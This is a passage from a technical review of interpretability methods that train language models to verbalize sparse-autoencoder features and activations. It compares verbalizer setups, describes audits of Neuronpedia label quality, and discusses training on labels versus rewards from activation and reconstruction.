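Li and colleagues suggest that the abilities Gemma gained from instruction tuning outweighed the small change in its internal vectors. Taken literally, the hypothesis fails here, because a different model gave the better descriptions.

The results better fit a weaker version, in which a verbalizer does well if its internal vectors resemble the target's. To measure this resemblance, the researchers ran both models on the text that most activates each SAE feature and compared how strongly the models' vectors pointed in the feature's direction at each token. The correlation with the target was 0.94 for Llama-3-8B, 0.89 for the Instruct version, 0.54 for the 70B model with the fitted projection, and almost exactly zero for Qwen. The verbalizers ranked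 in the same order on full activations and differences.

Nothing makes two separately trained models store the same concept in the same direction, so Qwen could show a correlation of zero and still represent city names equally well along another direction. A projection can correct for this difference in directions if it is accurate enough. Fitting one in advance raised the 70B model's agreement score from 63.9 to 74.1, two points below the target's own score, and nearly tripled its score on full activations.

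The comparison with Qwen is therefore not quite fair, because Qwen started from a random projection and Li and colleagues did not report a version with a fitted one. If fitting helped Qwen even half as much as it helped the 70B model, most of the six-point gap in agreement would disappear. The gap on full activations is much larger, and even the fitted projection left the 70B model 16 points behind the target. A linear map may not be able to convert everything, or one matrix per layer may not be enough. Either problem in translating between models could explain the remaining gap without special self-knowledge.

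Other experiments in the same paper more directly support an advantage in self-explanation. The verbalizer had to predict how the target's answer would change if researchers replaced some of the target's activations with those from another prompt. The correct answers came from running the target. When Qwen was the target, Qwen got 64% of the answers exactly right and Llama got 54%. When Llama was the target, Llama got 49% and Qwen got 42%. But Qwen still scored 60% for itself when it received no activation vector. Much of its advantage therefore came from something other than reading the vector, most likely its tendency to give the same answers as its own original version.

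Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, raise a related objection to tests on whole activations. In these tests, a target model processes a text about, say, a country, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency from the target's vectors. Across six such tasks, a fine-tuned Llama verbalizer was right 64% of the time, and so was the ordinary Llama model when given the text instead of the vectors. The verbalizer could therefore have recovered the country's name from the vectors and supplied the currency from its own training, without revealing what the target had learned. In another experiment, the verbalizer had learned facts that the target had not, and it tended to answer with those facts.

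The objection applies less directly to SAE features, because a decoder direction doesn't come from a particular text that the verbalizer could reconstruct. But a verbalizer can still add details that the vector doesn't represent. For example, it could describe a vector for "Everest" as being about tourism if labels about tourism were common in training.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues also had Ministral-8B verbalize Llama's activations. Even when fine-tuned to do this, Ministral was right only 0% to 20% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 41% to 84% for Llama verbalizing its own activations. Qwen also did poorly on full activations. The experiment used activations from only one layer, and the researchers describe it as a first attempt at verbalizing across model families.

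### SAEVerbalizer

Meng and colleagues changed where and how the vector enters the model. Li and colleagues put vectors from every layer into the embedding layer, but SAEVerbalizer injects a decoder direction at the layer the SAE describes. It also adds the direction to the vectors already there instead of replacing them. If $\mathbf{h}_1, \dots, \mathbf{h}_S$ are the model's vectors at the last $S$ tokens of the prompt, the injection is

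$$\mathbf{h}'_s = \mathbf{h}_s + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_2}, \qquad \bar{n} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\lVert\mathbf{h}_s\rVert_2$$

Dividing $\mathbf{v}$ by its length removes differences in length between features, and multiplying by the average length $\bar{n}$ scales the result to the vectors it is added to. Meng and colleagues use four tokens and $\alpha = 0.2$. If the four vectors have lengths of 90, 100, 100 and 110, the average is 100, so the method adds a vector of length 20 in the feature's direction to each.

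Training freezes the embedding layer and every layer up to the injection. The injected direction never passes through those layers, so training them could not help the model interpret it. But it could change the vectors at the injection layer, where the SAE's directions might then no longer mean the same thing. The layers above learn to complete the sentence "The target concept is:" with the feature's label, again with a cross-entropy loss on the label's tokens.

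The verbalizers are Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 27 billion parameters, and each one learns the features of a single SAE with 262,000 entries. After filtering the Neuronpedia labels, the researchers train each verbalizer on 12,000 to 48,000 of them. Meng and colleagues test each verbalizer on three sets of held-out features:

- 1,000 features whose labels passed the same filter as the training labels ("standard")
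- 1,000 features whose labels passed a stricter filter ("strict")
- 200 features that passed the stricter filter and come from the start of the dictionary ("early"), which these SAEs prioritize during training

The score is the percentage of descriptions that a judge model accepts as matching the label, including broader or narrower ones. The table shows results after training on 12,000 pairs.

| Model | Layer | Standard | Strict | Early |
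|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7 | 19.6 | 14.6 | 33.0 |
| | 13 | 18.7 | 17.1 | 27.0 |
| | 17 | 8.9 | 8.6 | 14.5 |
| | 22 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 7.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9 | 32.9 | 35.2 | 51.5 |
| | 17 | 29.4 | 30.4 | 44.5 |
| | 22 | 21.9 | 20.6 | 27.5 |
| | 29 | 11.2 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16 | 48.1 | 49.2 | 80.5 |
| | 31 | 39.4 | 39.6 | 62.0 |
| | 40 | 40.3 | 37.1 | 55.5 |
| | 53 | 24.5 | 20.2 | 46.0 |

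Larger models do better, and scores generally fall at later layers. One likely reason is that injecting the vector late leaves fewer layers to turn it into words. The 1B model has 26 layers, so only three come after layer 22. But each row also uses a different SAE, and features in later layers may simply be harder to describe. Injecting the late features at an earlier layer would help distinguish these explanations. Li and colleagues found that injection at the embedding layer works for features from all layers, and that their verbalizer barely uses the layer number in the prompt. When that number was wrong, about 75% of the words in its descriptions stayed the same.

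With 48,000 pairs, the 27B model at layer 16 improved to 52.3% on the standard set and 56.1% on the strict set, and stayed at 80.5% on the early features. Even the best result on the standard and strict sets leaves about half of the descriptions without a match. These scores are not comparable with Li and colleagues' 76.2, which is an average of graded ratings for a different model and a different set of labels.

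Most of the gain came from very little training:

| Training pairs | Standard | Strict | Early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,500 | 36.4 | 41.3 | 74.0 |
| 6,000 | 41.8 | 44.2 | 76.0 |
| 12,000 | 48.1 | 49.2 | 80.5 |
| 48,000 | 52.3 | 56.1 | 80.5 |

The untrained model is probably better than the jump from about 2% to between 36% and 74% suggests. It had one attempt at a fixed strength, with a prompt about an "internal intervention" and none of the tuning that SelfIE depends on. As with the vector $\mathbf{b}$ in Pepper and colleagues' adapter, the first few hundred labels may mostly teach the model what kind of answer to give. The slower rise after that is probably better evidence that the model is learning to read more vectors. Results for the early features hardly improve beyond 1,500 pairs, while those for the other two sets are still improving at 48,000.

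Training also makes injection strength matter much less. Meng and colleagues trained separate verbalizers with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 1, and the scores on each test set stayed within about three points of one another. At 0.01 they fell sharply, to 18.9% on the standard set. Each verbalizer used the same strength in training and testing, so the results don't show that a trained verbalizer would still work at a different strength. Training does remove the need to search for a separate scale for each feature.

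Some of the descriptions are more exact than their labels. One feature is most active on the word "forever" in many contexts. Its label is "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but the verbalizer wrote "forever". For a feature that responds to words beginning with "gu", such as "guarana" and "Gucci", it wrote "gu- prefix". The untrained Gemma 2B could not name this kind of spelling pattern for "Char". Meng and colleagues selected these examples, so they don't show how often the verbalizer does this well.

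In another set of selected examples, two directions were injected at once, each at half strength. Features for coffee and for love and enthusiasm produced the description "love of coffee", and features for river names and for overflowing produced "river overflow". A model that had only memorized a label for each direction would be unlikely to combine them like this.

### Transfer to other SAEs and other models

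A verbalizer saves the most work if it also works on SAEs it was not trained on. Meng and colleagues tested the 27B verbalizer for layer 16 on features from a smaller SAE for the same layer, with 65,000 entries. Without further training, it matched 64.4% of the labels on the standard set, 65.9% on the strict set and 56.5% on the early features. The first two figures are higher than those for the SAE it was trained on, probably because the smaller SAE has broader features, which are easier to describe.

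Both SAEs describe vectors from the same layer, so a direction should mean the same thing in either one. The smaller SAE may also contain directions that closely resemble some in the training set. A nearest-neighbor baseline like Li and colleagues' would show how much of the score comes from this overlap, but Meng and colleagues compare their verbalizers only with the untrained model.

Moving to another model requires a translation, much like Li and colleagues' fitted projection. Meng and colleagues ran the same unlabeled web text through a small Gemma model and the 27B one, and trained an adapter $A(\mathbf{x}) = W\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}$ to predict the large model's vectors from the small model's. A decoder direction is something that gets added to a vector, so they translate it by the change it causes in the adapter's output:

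$$A(\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{v}) - A(\mathbf{h}) = W(\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{v}) + \mathbf{b} - W\mathbf{h} - \mathbf{b} = W\mathbf{v}$$

The constant $\mathbf{b}$ cancels, so the 27B verbalizer receives $W\mathbf{v}$. It was not trained on any labels for the small model's features. The table compares it with verbalizers built from the small models, each trained on 24,000 labels.

| Source of the features | Verbalizer | Standard | Strict | Early |
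|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, layer 7 | The 1B model itself | 17.6 | 14.7 | 35.5 |
| | 27B with adapter | 18.2 | 17.4 | 39.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 9 | The 4B model itself | 37.6 | 39.4 | 56.0 |
| | 27B with adapter | 32.8 | 32.1 | 49.0 |

The larger model described the 1B model's features at least as well as the 1B model did. The differences are small, each result comes from a single training run, and the researchers used the early features to decide when to stop training the adapter, so the larger model's advantage may not be real. But even a tie is notable, because the 1B model had the advantage of describing itself and had 24,000 labels for its own features. For the 4B model, self-description was clearly better, by five to seven points.

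A verbalizer therefore seems to need both a good match with the target's vectors and enough ability to describe them. The 1B model has the match but lacks the ability, and the adapter gives the 27B model only an approximate match. Using a large verbalizer saves the work of labeling a small model's features, but fewer than one in five descriptions matched on the standard set, so the 1B model's features would still need another method.

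## Errors in the labels used as ground truth

Li and colleagues, who call their training labels ground truth, define the correct description of a direction $\mathbf{v}$ as the one that best predicts where the direction is active:

$$E^{*} = \arg\max_{E}\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{corr}_t\big(a_{\mathbf{v}}(x,t),\ \hat a(x,t,E)\big)\big]$$

Here $a_{\mathbf{v}}(x,t)$ is the true activation at token $t$ of text $x$, and $\hat a(x,t,E)$ is a simulator's prediction from the description $E$. By this definition, no description has a higher simulation score than the label.

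For SAE features, however, the labels came from Neuronpedia, not from such a search. Pepper and colleagues call such labels noisy because an explainer writes each one once from a few examples. On the simulation test, the Neuronpedia labels scored 43.3, while the verbalizer trained on them scored 45.1. So at least some of the labels are not the best descriptions as the formula defines them, but the scores don't show how many are wrong.

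### Three audits

Meng and colleagues checked the labels by hand before building their training set. They drew 200 random features from an SAE with 262,144 features for layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the contexts that activated the feature most strongly had no coherent pattern. Of the remaining 45, the Neuronpedia label was accurate for 23 and inaccurate for 22. So 11.5% of the sample had both a coherent pattern and an accurate label, and the share across the whole SAE could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 17%.

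In *DECODE*, three interpretability researchers sorted the 16,384 features of a Gemma 2 9B SAE into categories. Each feature had descriptions from three explainers. In sessions of about two hours, the researchers assigned final categories to 88, 85 and 106 features by hand, and a classifier trained on each researcher's choices labeled the rest.

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
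| Well explained | 51% | 46% | 45% |
| Noisy activation (no coherent pattern) | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| Descriptions missed a shared word form or context | 5% | 9% | 9% |
| One concept split arbitrarily between two features | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The agreement between the columns provides limited reassurance because classifiers categorized nearly all the features in the table. One of the researchers behind the system, with help from Claude Opus 4.8, later reexamined all 233 features that the experts had sorted by hand. Measured against the labels from this review, the experts' original labels had an F1 of 0.60 to 0.65, averaged over the five categories, and the classifiers' labels had 0.23 to 0.29. The hand-sorted features give shares similar to the table's, with 47% to 58% well explained, but they aren't a random sample because the system steers experts toward ambiguous cases.

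Li and colleagues started from disagreements. They took 100 of their verbalizer's descriptions that the judge had scored zero against the label, and looked for the cause:

- In about 43% of cases the label was wrong or ambiguous.
- In 27% the verbalizer was wrong.
- In 18% the feature was active on fewer than one token in 100,000, which left too few examples to characterize it.
- In 11% the judge had wrongly rejected a good description.

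They conclude that automated scores may understate how good the verbalizer is. But they also count the rare features as verbalizer errors, which brings the verbalizer's share to about 45%, about the same as the labels' share. The audit also left out cases where the verbalizer repeated a wrong label, because the judge scores those highly. The 43% is therefore not an estimate of how many Neuronpedia labels are wrong, and the audit doesn't show whether the average agreement score of 76 is too low or too high.

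### Why 11.5% and about half can both be right

The two audits of Gemma features are easier to compare if we split each result into two factors:

$$\text{share usable} = \text{share coherent} \times \text{share of those with an accurate description}$$

For Meng and colleagues, this is 0.225 × 0.51 = 0.115. In *DECODE*, 53% to 56% of features are left after removing the noisy and split ones, and 84% to 91% of these are well explained. Both factors are roughly twice as large in *DECODE*.

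Much of the difference in coherence probably comes from the SAEs. The SAE that Meng and colleagues audited has 16 times as many entries, and its training prioritizes those at the start of the dictionary. Meng and colleagues noticed that features with usable labels were more common there, but a random sample contains few of these early entries.

Label quality also varies by layer. After filtering, layer 31 had enough good labels for only the smallest of the three training sets, which implies that it had between 14,200 and 26,200, or 5% to 10% of the dictionary. Layer 16 of the same model had at least 50,200, or 19%, so an audit of that layer would probably have produced a better figure than 11.5%.

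Some of the 155 features may also have had a pattern that the reviewers missed. The reviewers looked for contexts with similar meanings, and a feature that responds to "guarana", "Gucci" and "Guillaume" seems incoherent until someone notices that all three words start with "gu". One of the experts in *DECODE* said that surface patterns were easier to overlook than semantic ones. Features with a clear effect on the output but no pattern in their input, like the one that promotes words about reputation, would also count as incoherent.

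The choice of contexts probably had the opposite effect. The experts in *DECODE* saw examples from four activation levels, which should make a feature look less coherent than if they had seen only its strongest contexts, yet they found more coherent features.

The use of three explainers is a likely reason for the accuracy of the descriptions. A pattern that one explainer misses may appear in another's description, and at least one of the three had read contexts from all four levels. Meng and colleagues, by contrast, judged a single label per feature. Neither audit provides a general error rate, so anyone who wants to train on labels from another SAE or layer would have to check a sample of those labels.

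### Separating the sources of error

One case from Li and colleagues shows how a wrong label can make a good verbalizer look bad. A feature in layer 9 of Llama-3.1-8B is active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". Its Neuronpedia label is "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes". The verbalizer's description was "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts", which is right. The two descriptions have nothing in common, so a judge that sees only them should give the verbalizer a low score.

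Here the feature has a clear pattern and the explainer missed it, perhaps because its examples came from technical text. *SAEExplainer* reports a similar mistake for a feature that Neuronpedia describes as third-person singular verbs, a plausible but wrong generalization. Other disagreements have different causes and need different repairs:

| Source of error | What happens | Repair |
|---|---|---|
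| Incoherent feature | No short description fits, but the explainer writes one anyway | Leave the feature out |
| Wrong description | The explainer misses a pattern that is there | Write a new description |
| Rare activation | There are too few contexts to write or check a description | Search more text, or generate some |
| Mistaken judge | The judge rejects a description that fits the label | Keep the label and change the judge |

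Training on an incoherent feature's label is worse than wasting an example, because it rewards the verbalizer for answering confidently when there is nothing to describe. Rewriting the description would not help, although it would completely solve the problem with the "rather than" feature.

A generation test can help tell these cases apart. Pepper and colleagues ran one on features from Llama Scope, the collection of SAEs that Li and colleagues also used. For about a third of the features, no text written from the label or its paraphrases activated the feature. The trained adapter's descriptions failed just as often, so many of these failures may not be due to wrong labels. Many of the features are probably rare, or need more context than the test's very short conversations provide.

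A label is most clearly wrong when every version of it fails and another description always works. Pepper and colleagues found this for 87 of 3,243 Llama Scope features (2.7%) and 30 of 4,541 features in an SAE from Goodfire (0.7%). These counts are minimums because they exclude labels that work occasionally and wrong labels for which the adapter had no perfect replacement. For example, the event-handler feature's label mentions only completing a code snippet, and it produced activating text 2% of the time. The label is useless as a description, but even one activating text in the test would keep it from counting as a complete failure.

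### How a verbalizer can outscore its labels

As Pepper and colleagues suggest, errors in individual labels can cancel out in training. This is possible because the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the verbalizer's probability for each description matches how often that description labels similar vectors.

Suppose 100 features have nearly the same direction and all respond to phrases of contrast. The explainer labels 70 of them "contrasts" and gives the other 30 various wrong labels. A verbalizer with the lowest possible loss gives "contrasts" a probability of 0.7 and every other label a small probability. If it always outputs the most probable label, it correctly labels all 100 features "contrasts", although 30% of its training labels were wrong.

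This depends on the wrong labels being different from one another. If the explainer had labeled 60 of the features "technical terms" and 40 "contrasts", the verbalizer would answer "technical terms" for all 100, and would be wrong every time even though 40 of the labels were right. Training on many labels therefore removes scattered errors but spreads common ones to features that had correct labels. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi found one such common error in explainers, whose descriptions tend to be too broad. A verbalizer trained on those descriptions would learn to make the same error.

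Li and colleagues measured a small lead, 45.1 against 43.3, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. A version fine-tuned with LoRA did slightly better, at 45.6. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's descriptions scored only 42.7 at predicting activation, below the labels, even though it agreed with the labels more than any other verbalizer in the study.

The measurement also has a problem, because Li and colleagues trained their simulator on Neuronpedia labels too, together with text that activates the features. The simulator may therefore work best with descriptions in Neuronpedia's usual style, and a verbalizer that writes the most typical label for a vector could score well for its wording alone. The simulator could also have learned the explainer's mistakes. If features that respond to "rather than" are often labeled "technical terms", the simulator will learn to predict activation on "rather than" when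 given that label. The description would then score well even though no human reader could predict those activations from it.

The labels benefit from both effects, so this dependence alone doesn't explain why the verbalizer scored higher. But it makes a difference of 1.8 points hard to interpret. Repeating the test with a simulator that had no such training, as Choi and colleagues did for their neuron descriptions, would help.

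Better evidence comes from tests that don't use this simulator. With the 70B Llama model, the descriptions by Pepper and colleagues beat their training labels both at producing activating text and at recognizing it. On Llama Scope the results were mixed:

| Source of the description | Texts that activate the feature | Detection (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original label | 36.6% | 0.722 |
| Label and five paraphrases | 41.1% | 0.712 |
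| Simple adapter, Llama Scope labels | 46.1% | 0.706 |
| Adapter with low-rank matrix, Llama Scope labels | 44.6% | 0.722 |
| Simple adapter, Goodfire labels | 47.6% | 0.677 |

The adapters' descriptions were better than the original labels for writing text that activates a feature, but no better for recognizing it. This is possibly because the descriptions are more specific, which helps a writer but can make a scorer reject valid contexts. The adapter trained on Goodfire's labels fits this pattern, scoring best on generation and worst on detection. Pepper and colleagues suggest that Goodfire's labels may be of higher quality, or may suit instruction-tuned models better.

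Part of the adapters' lead may also come from selection. Each source provided six candidates, and the researchers kept the one that scored best in a first round, then scored it again in a new round so that a lucky first result would not count. But the adapter's candidates come from six injection scales and can differ in meaning, while paraphrases of a wrong label are all wrong. The adapter therefore gains more from selecting candidates by measured activations.

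### What a filter keeps

Meng and colleagues filtered the labels with a language model, Qwen3-30B, in response to their audit. For each feature, the model receives the label and up to 12 of the contexts where the feature activates most strongly, with up to 18 tokens on either side of the most active token. It rates how consistent the activations are and how specific the label is, each from 1 to 5, and judges whether the label fits each context.

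| Requirement | First stage | Second stage, training | Second stage, strict test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of activations | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Specificity of the label | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Share of contexts that fit | 75% | 87.5% | 87.5% |

The second stage uses only the first eight contexts, and the label must fit at least seven of them. The label must also have a single meaning, so a list such as "recipes, tennis" gets a low rating even if every context matches one of the items. The researchers inspected 50 of the pairs that passed and found them generally sound.

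The filter would reject the label for the "rather than" feature, because "technical terms" doesn't describe the marked words. But it wouldn't catch a label that is too narrow. For the lateness feature, "flight delays" would pass with top ratings, because the filter doesn't use weaker activations. It doesn't use inactive text either, so only the judge's opinion of how specific a label is protects against overly broad labels.

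The judge's instructions also favor some kinds of feature over others. They require the judge to assess the most active token and its role in the sentence, and to give no credit for a match with the general topic. A feature for one word, such as "forever" or "sometimes", can easily meet this standard. Features that track the tone or subject of a long passage are less likely to pass, and polysemantic features will probably almost always fail. A verbalizer trained only on the labels that pass therefore sees few examples of these features.

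The test sets have the same bias, because their labels passed the same filter. The best verbalizer's 52% match rate on the standard test set applies to features with clear contexts and specific labels, which may be a small minority of the dictionary. Meng and colleagues did not compare their verbalizers with one trained on unfiltered labels, so we don't know how much the filter helped.

The number of labels that passed helps explain why verbalizers did worst at late layers. Agreement was lowest at layer 22 of the 1B model and layer 29 of the 4B model, but each had more than 50,000 labels that passed, more than any other layer tested in these two models. An explainer that reads contexts can evidently describe many late features, so the late injection is a more likely cause of the low agreement than the features being hard to describe.

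Keeping only the labels with the highest prediction scores would take less work, but it seems risky. In *DECODE*, a baseline that used only score thresholds put 58% of the noisy features in the "well explained" category. A rule can also score well without using the label. In Neuronpedia's fuzzing runs for GPT-2 features, the inactive passages had 3.6 marked tokens on average and the active ones 1.9. Chen's mark-counting rule, which used only the counts within a run, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.90 on 500 new features, against 0.84 for the language models. Chen did not find that the models were using the counts, and the ranking of features may still be informative, but a stored score of 0.84 is weak evidence that a label is right.

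### Agreement and accuracy

Even with a perfect judge, scoring two verbalizers by agreement with labels can rank the less accurate one higher. Suppose that of 1,000 test features, 800 have correct labels and 200 have wrong ones. Both verbalizers are right on 600 of the correctly labeled features. On the other 200, verbalizer A is right 100 times and repeats the wrong label 40 times, while verbalizer B is right 20 times and repeats the wrong label 160 times. A is right more often overall (700 times to 620), but B agrees with more labels (760 to 640).

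| Verbalizer | Right and agrees with label | Right but disagrees | Wrong but agrees | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 100 | 40 | 64% | 70% |
| B | 600 | 20 | 160 | 76% | 62% |

B gets the higher score because it has learned the explainer's mistakes.

A lenient judge adds more errors. Meng and colleagues tell their judge to accept a description that is narrower or broader than the label, or strongly associated with it. Suppose a feature responds only to calculus and its label is "mathematics". The judge would probably accept "calculus", which is right, but also "algebra", which is wrong, and "science", which is far too broad.

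This leniency is reasonable because a strict judge might reject an improvement, such as a verbalizer correctly writing "forever" when the label is "lasting, enduring, eternal states". But a judge that sees only the two descriptions cannot tell whether a narrower description is right. The judge does reject unrelated answers, since the untrained model matched only about 2% of the labels. A verbalizer that always answered with a broad topic would be a harder test of its leniency. The judge is also the same Qwen model that filtered the labels, so any systematic error it makes would affect both the test set and the score.

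Li and colleagues use a graded scale, which penalizes some of these mismatches. They ask the judge whether a description accurately states when the feature activates, but give it only the description and the label. In one example from their prompt, "mentions of jazz musicians and concerts" scores four out of five against the label "references to music". The description gets the same score whether the feature responds to all music, in which case the description leaves out most of what activates it, or only to jazz, in which case the label is wrong.

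The reported agreement between this judge and a person is 81%, which includes partial credit for near matches. The person looked at 100 pairs of outputs and chose the better one in each, or called it a tie. The judge made exactly the same choice in 64 pairs and the opposite one in three. Like the judge, the person compared the outputs with their labels, so the check shows that the judge measures similarity to a label reasonably well, but not that the labels are right. For the "rather than" feature, running the model on a few sentences with that phrase and a few about algorithms would settle which description is correct.

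## Training on measured activation or reconstruction instead of labels

Researchers can train a verbalizer on measured activation or reconstruction instead of labels. If the reward comes from running the model, the verbalizer is no longer rewarded for repeating a wrong label.

### Rewarding descriptions that activate the feature

*SAEExplainer* still begins with labels. A copy of the target model learns to describe decoder directions from 10,000 to 40,000 default Neuronpedia labels, which GPT-4o-mini wrote. The trained copy then writes six descriptions for each of 5,000 or 10,000 new features. Another language model writes four short texts from each description, and the software runs these through the target model. The score of a description $e$ is the highest activation that any of its texts $\mathcal{T}_e$ produces:

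$$s(e) = \max_{t \in \mathcal{T}_e} a(t)$$

For each feature, the highest-scoring description becomes the preferred answer, and the best description that scores at least 15% lower becomes the rejected answer. If the six scores are 40, 37, 31, 12, 0 and 0, the description scoring 40 is preferred and the one scoring 31 is rejected, because 37 is too close to 40. Both descriptions in a pair may be reasonable, and because each is scored on only four texts, the gap between them could be luck. A description that fails completely becomes the rejected answer only when no better one is at least 15% below the top score. The method drops a feature if none of its six descriptions scores above a minimum, so training excludes features that the first stage can't describe at all.

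The score depends on text that another model wrote, so ordinary gradient training can't pass through it. The researchers instead use direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers. With $y_w$ as the preferred description, $y_l$ as the rejected one and $x$ as the prompt with the injected vector, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

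Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before this round, and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If training then raises the log-probability of the preferred description by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 3, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the value inside $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.47. The loss uses only the order of the two descriptions' scores, so a gap of 15% counts as much as a gap of 100%.

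In a second round, the improved model writes new descriptions, usually for the same features, and trains on the resulting pairs. For an 8B or 9B model, the whole process takes about ten hours on one GPU, most of it spent collecting scores.

### Results against stronger explainers

The researchers tested two layers in each of three models, with 300 held-out features per layer. As in the tests of SAGE, they measured generative accuracy, the share of texts written from a description that strongly activate the feature. The comparison included labels that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 wrote for the same features after reading their activating contexts.

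| Model and layer | Default labels | Claude labels | GPT-5 labels | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 38.9 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 27.8 | 49.4 | 49.3 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 33.9 | 55.7 | 54.5 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 27.9 | 49.7 | 46.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 37.6 | 44.4 | 35.3 | 53.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 16.2 | 18.8 | 18.6 | 26.6 |

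SAEExplainer scores highest in every row, and on the first layer it more than doubles the score of the default labels it started from. Much of the weakness of those labels comes from the explainer that wrote them, since Claude and GPT-5 usually score far higher with no extra training. SAEExplainer leads these two models by a few points on Llama and by more on Gemma 2 27B. In a significance test on layer 15 of Llama, its lead over GPT-5 is 5.9 points, but that figure uses a GPT-5 score of 52.5. With the 54.5 from the main results, the lead would be 3.9 points.

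SAEExplainer's labels did worse than others on some measures. On the Input score, which compares texts that should and should not activate the feature, they scored 84.3 in layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, while the Claude and GPT-5 labels both scored 86.3. With 300 features, that difference is within the noise. In layer 22 of Gemma 2 27B, their Output score was 38.3, compared with 40.0 for GPT-5 and 39.3 for Claude. Guessing would give 33.3. In two layers, texts meant to leave the feature inactive activated it slightly more with SAEExplainer's labels than with some of the others.

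Generative accuracy is close to what the training rewards, although the two use different prompts. In a more independent test, three annotators read a description of each feature and chose which of two similar texts activates it. On average, they were right on 43.7 of 50 features with SAEExplainer's descriptions, 40.7 with Claude's, 37.3 with GPT's and 31.0 with the default labels. Guessing would give 25. The sample is small, but the test includes hard negatives (similar texts that don't activate the feature), which most evaluations leave out.

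The researchers also checked for descriptions that fit many features. Among the tenth of feature pairs with the least similar decoder directions, they measured the share whose descriptions were in the most similar tenth. It was 15.9% for the default labels, 6.7% for Claude's and 3.7% for SAEExplainer's. The share would be 10% if descriptions were unrelated to directions, so the default labels did worse than chance.

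Labels remain important to the method. With a fixed budget of 15,000 features, using 10,000 labels and the same 5,000 features for both rounds of DPO worked better than using 5,000 labels and new features in each round.

### Does the highest activation favor narrow descriptions?

Measured activation can correct faulty labels, such as Neuronpedia's label for the Dart feature. Text written from that label failed to activate the feature. SAEExplainer describes the feature as references to the Dart programming language and its "dart:core" library, a particular file in the Flutter toolkit, the "Zone" class, and the terms "async" and "Future". A text written from this description reached an activation of 135.5, above the 80.6 that Neuronpedia had recorded as the feature's maximum.

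The new description is clearly closer, but its scope may still be wrong. The winning text puts nearly all of these terms in one sentence, so we can't tell which of them are needed to activate the feature, or whether it is active on ordinary Dart code without any of them. SAEExplainer similarly describes a Llama feature as film titles that include the word "Hates". The text that confirmed this contained three such titles, and testing a sentence like "she hates Mondays" would show whether the feature depends on film titles.

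The score does not reward a description for covering weaker activations. The feature for lateness, for example, reaches 9.4 on delayed flights but only 4.1 on a postponed wedding. Every text written from "flight delays" will score near 9. If a third of the texts written from "lateness or postponement" are about flights, there is an 80% chance that at least one of four will be, and the broader description will then score about as well. In the other 20% of cases it will score lower, although it is the better description. Averaging the activations instead of taking the highest would make this worse, because the broader description would nearly always score lower.

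The researchers found signs of this effect when they varied the number of candidate descriptions per feature on a layer of Gemma 2 9B. Each increase, from two candidates to six and then to ten, raised generative accuracy and lowered the Output score. They conclude that choosing among more candidates by maximum activation narrows the meaning of the descriptions, and they settled on six as a compromise. None of their tests measures how often a description misses contexts where the feature activates more weakly. A detection test with contexts from every activation level would measure this, and its result could also be part of the reward.

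### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use a reward that needs no activating text. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA), developed at Anthropic, consists of two models. A verbalizer $V$ receives a vector $\mathbf{h}$ from the target model and writes a text $z$ of up to 500 tokens. A reconstructor $R$ reads only this text and tries to rebuild the vector. Training minimizes the average squared error:

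$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h}}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid \mathbf{h})}\big[\lVert \mathbf{h} - R(z) \rVert_2^2\big]$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that lead to a smaller reconstruction error. The metric is the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average vector and 1 if it is perfect. For example, if the average vector has an error of 0.20 and the reconstructor has an error of 0.06, the share is 1 − 0.06/0.20 = 0.7.

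Both models need supervised training first, because an untrained verbalizer writes nonsense. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages of text and lists the four or five features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write this list from the vector at the passage's last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the vector from the list. After this stage, the reconstructions explain 30% to 40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raises this to 60% to 80%. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

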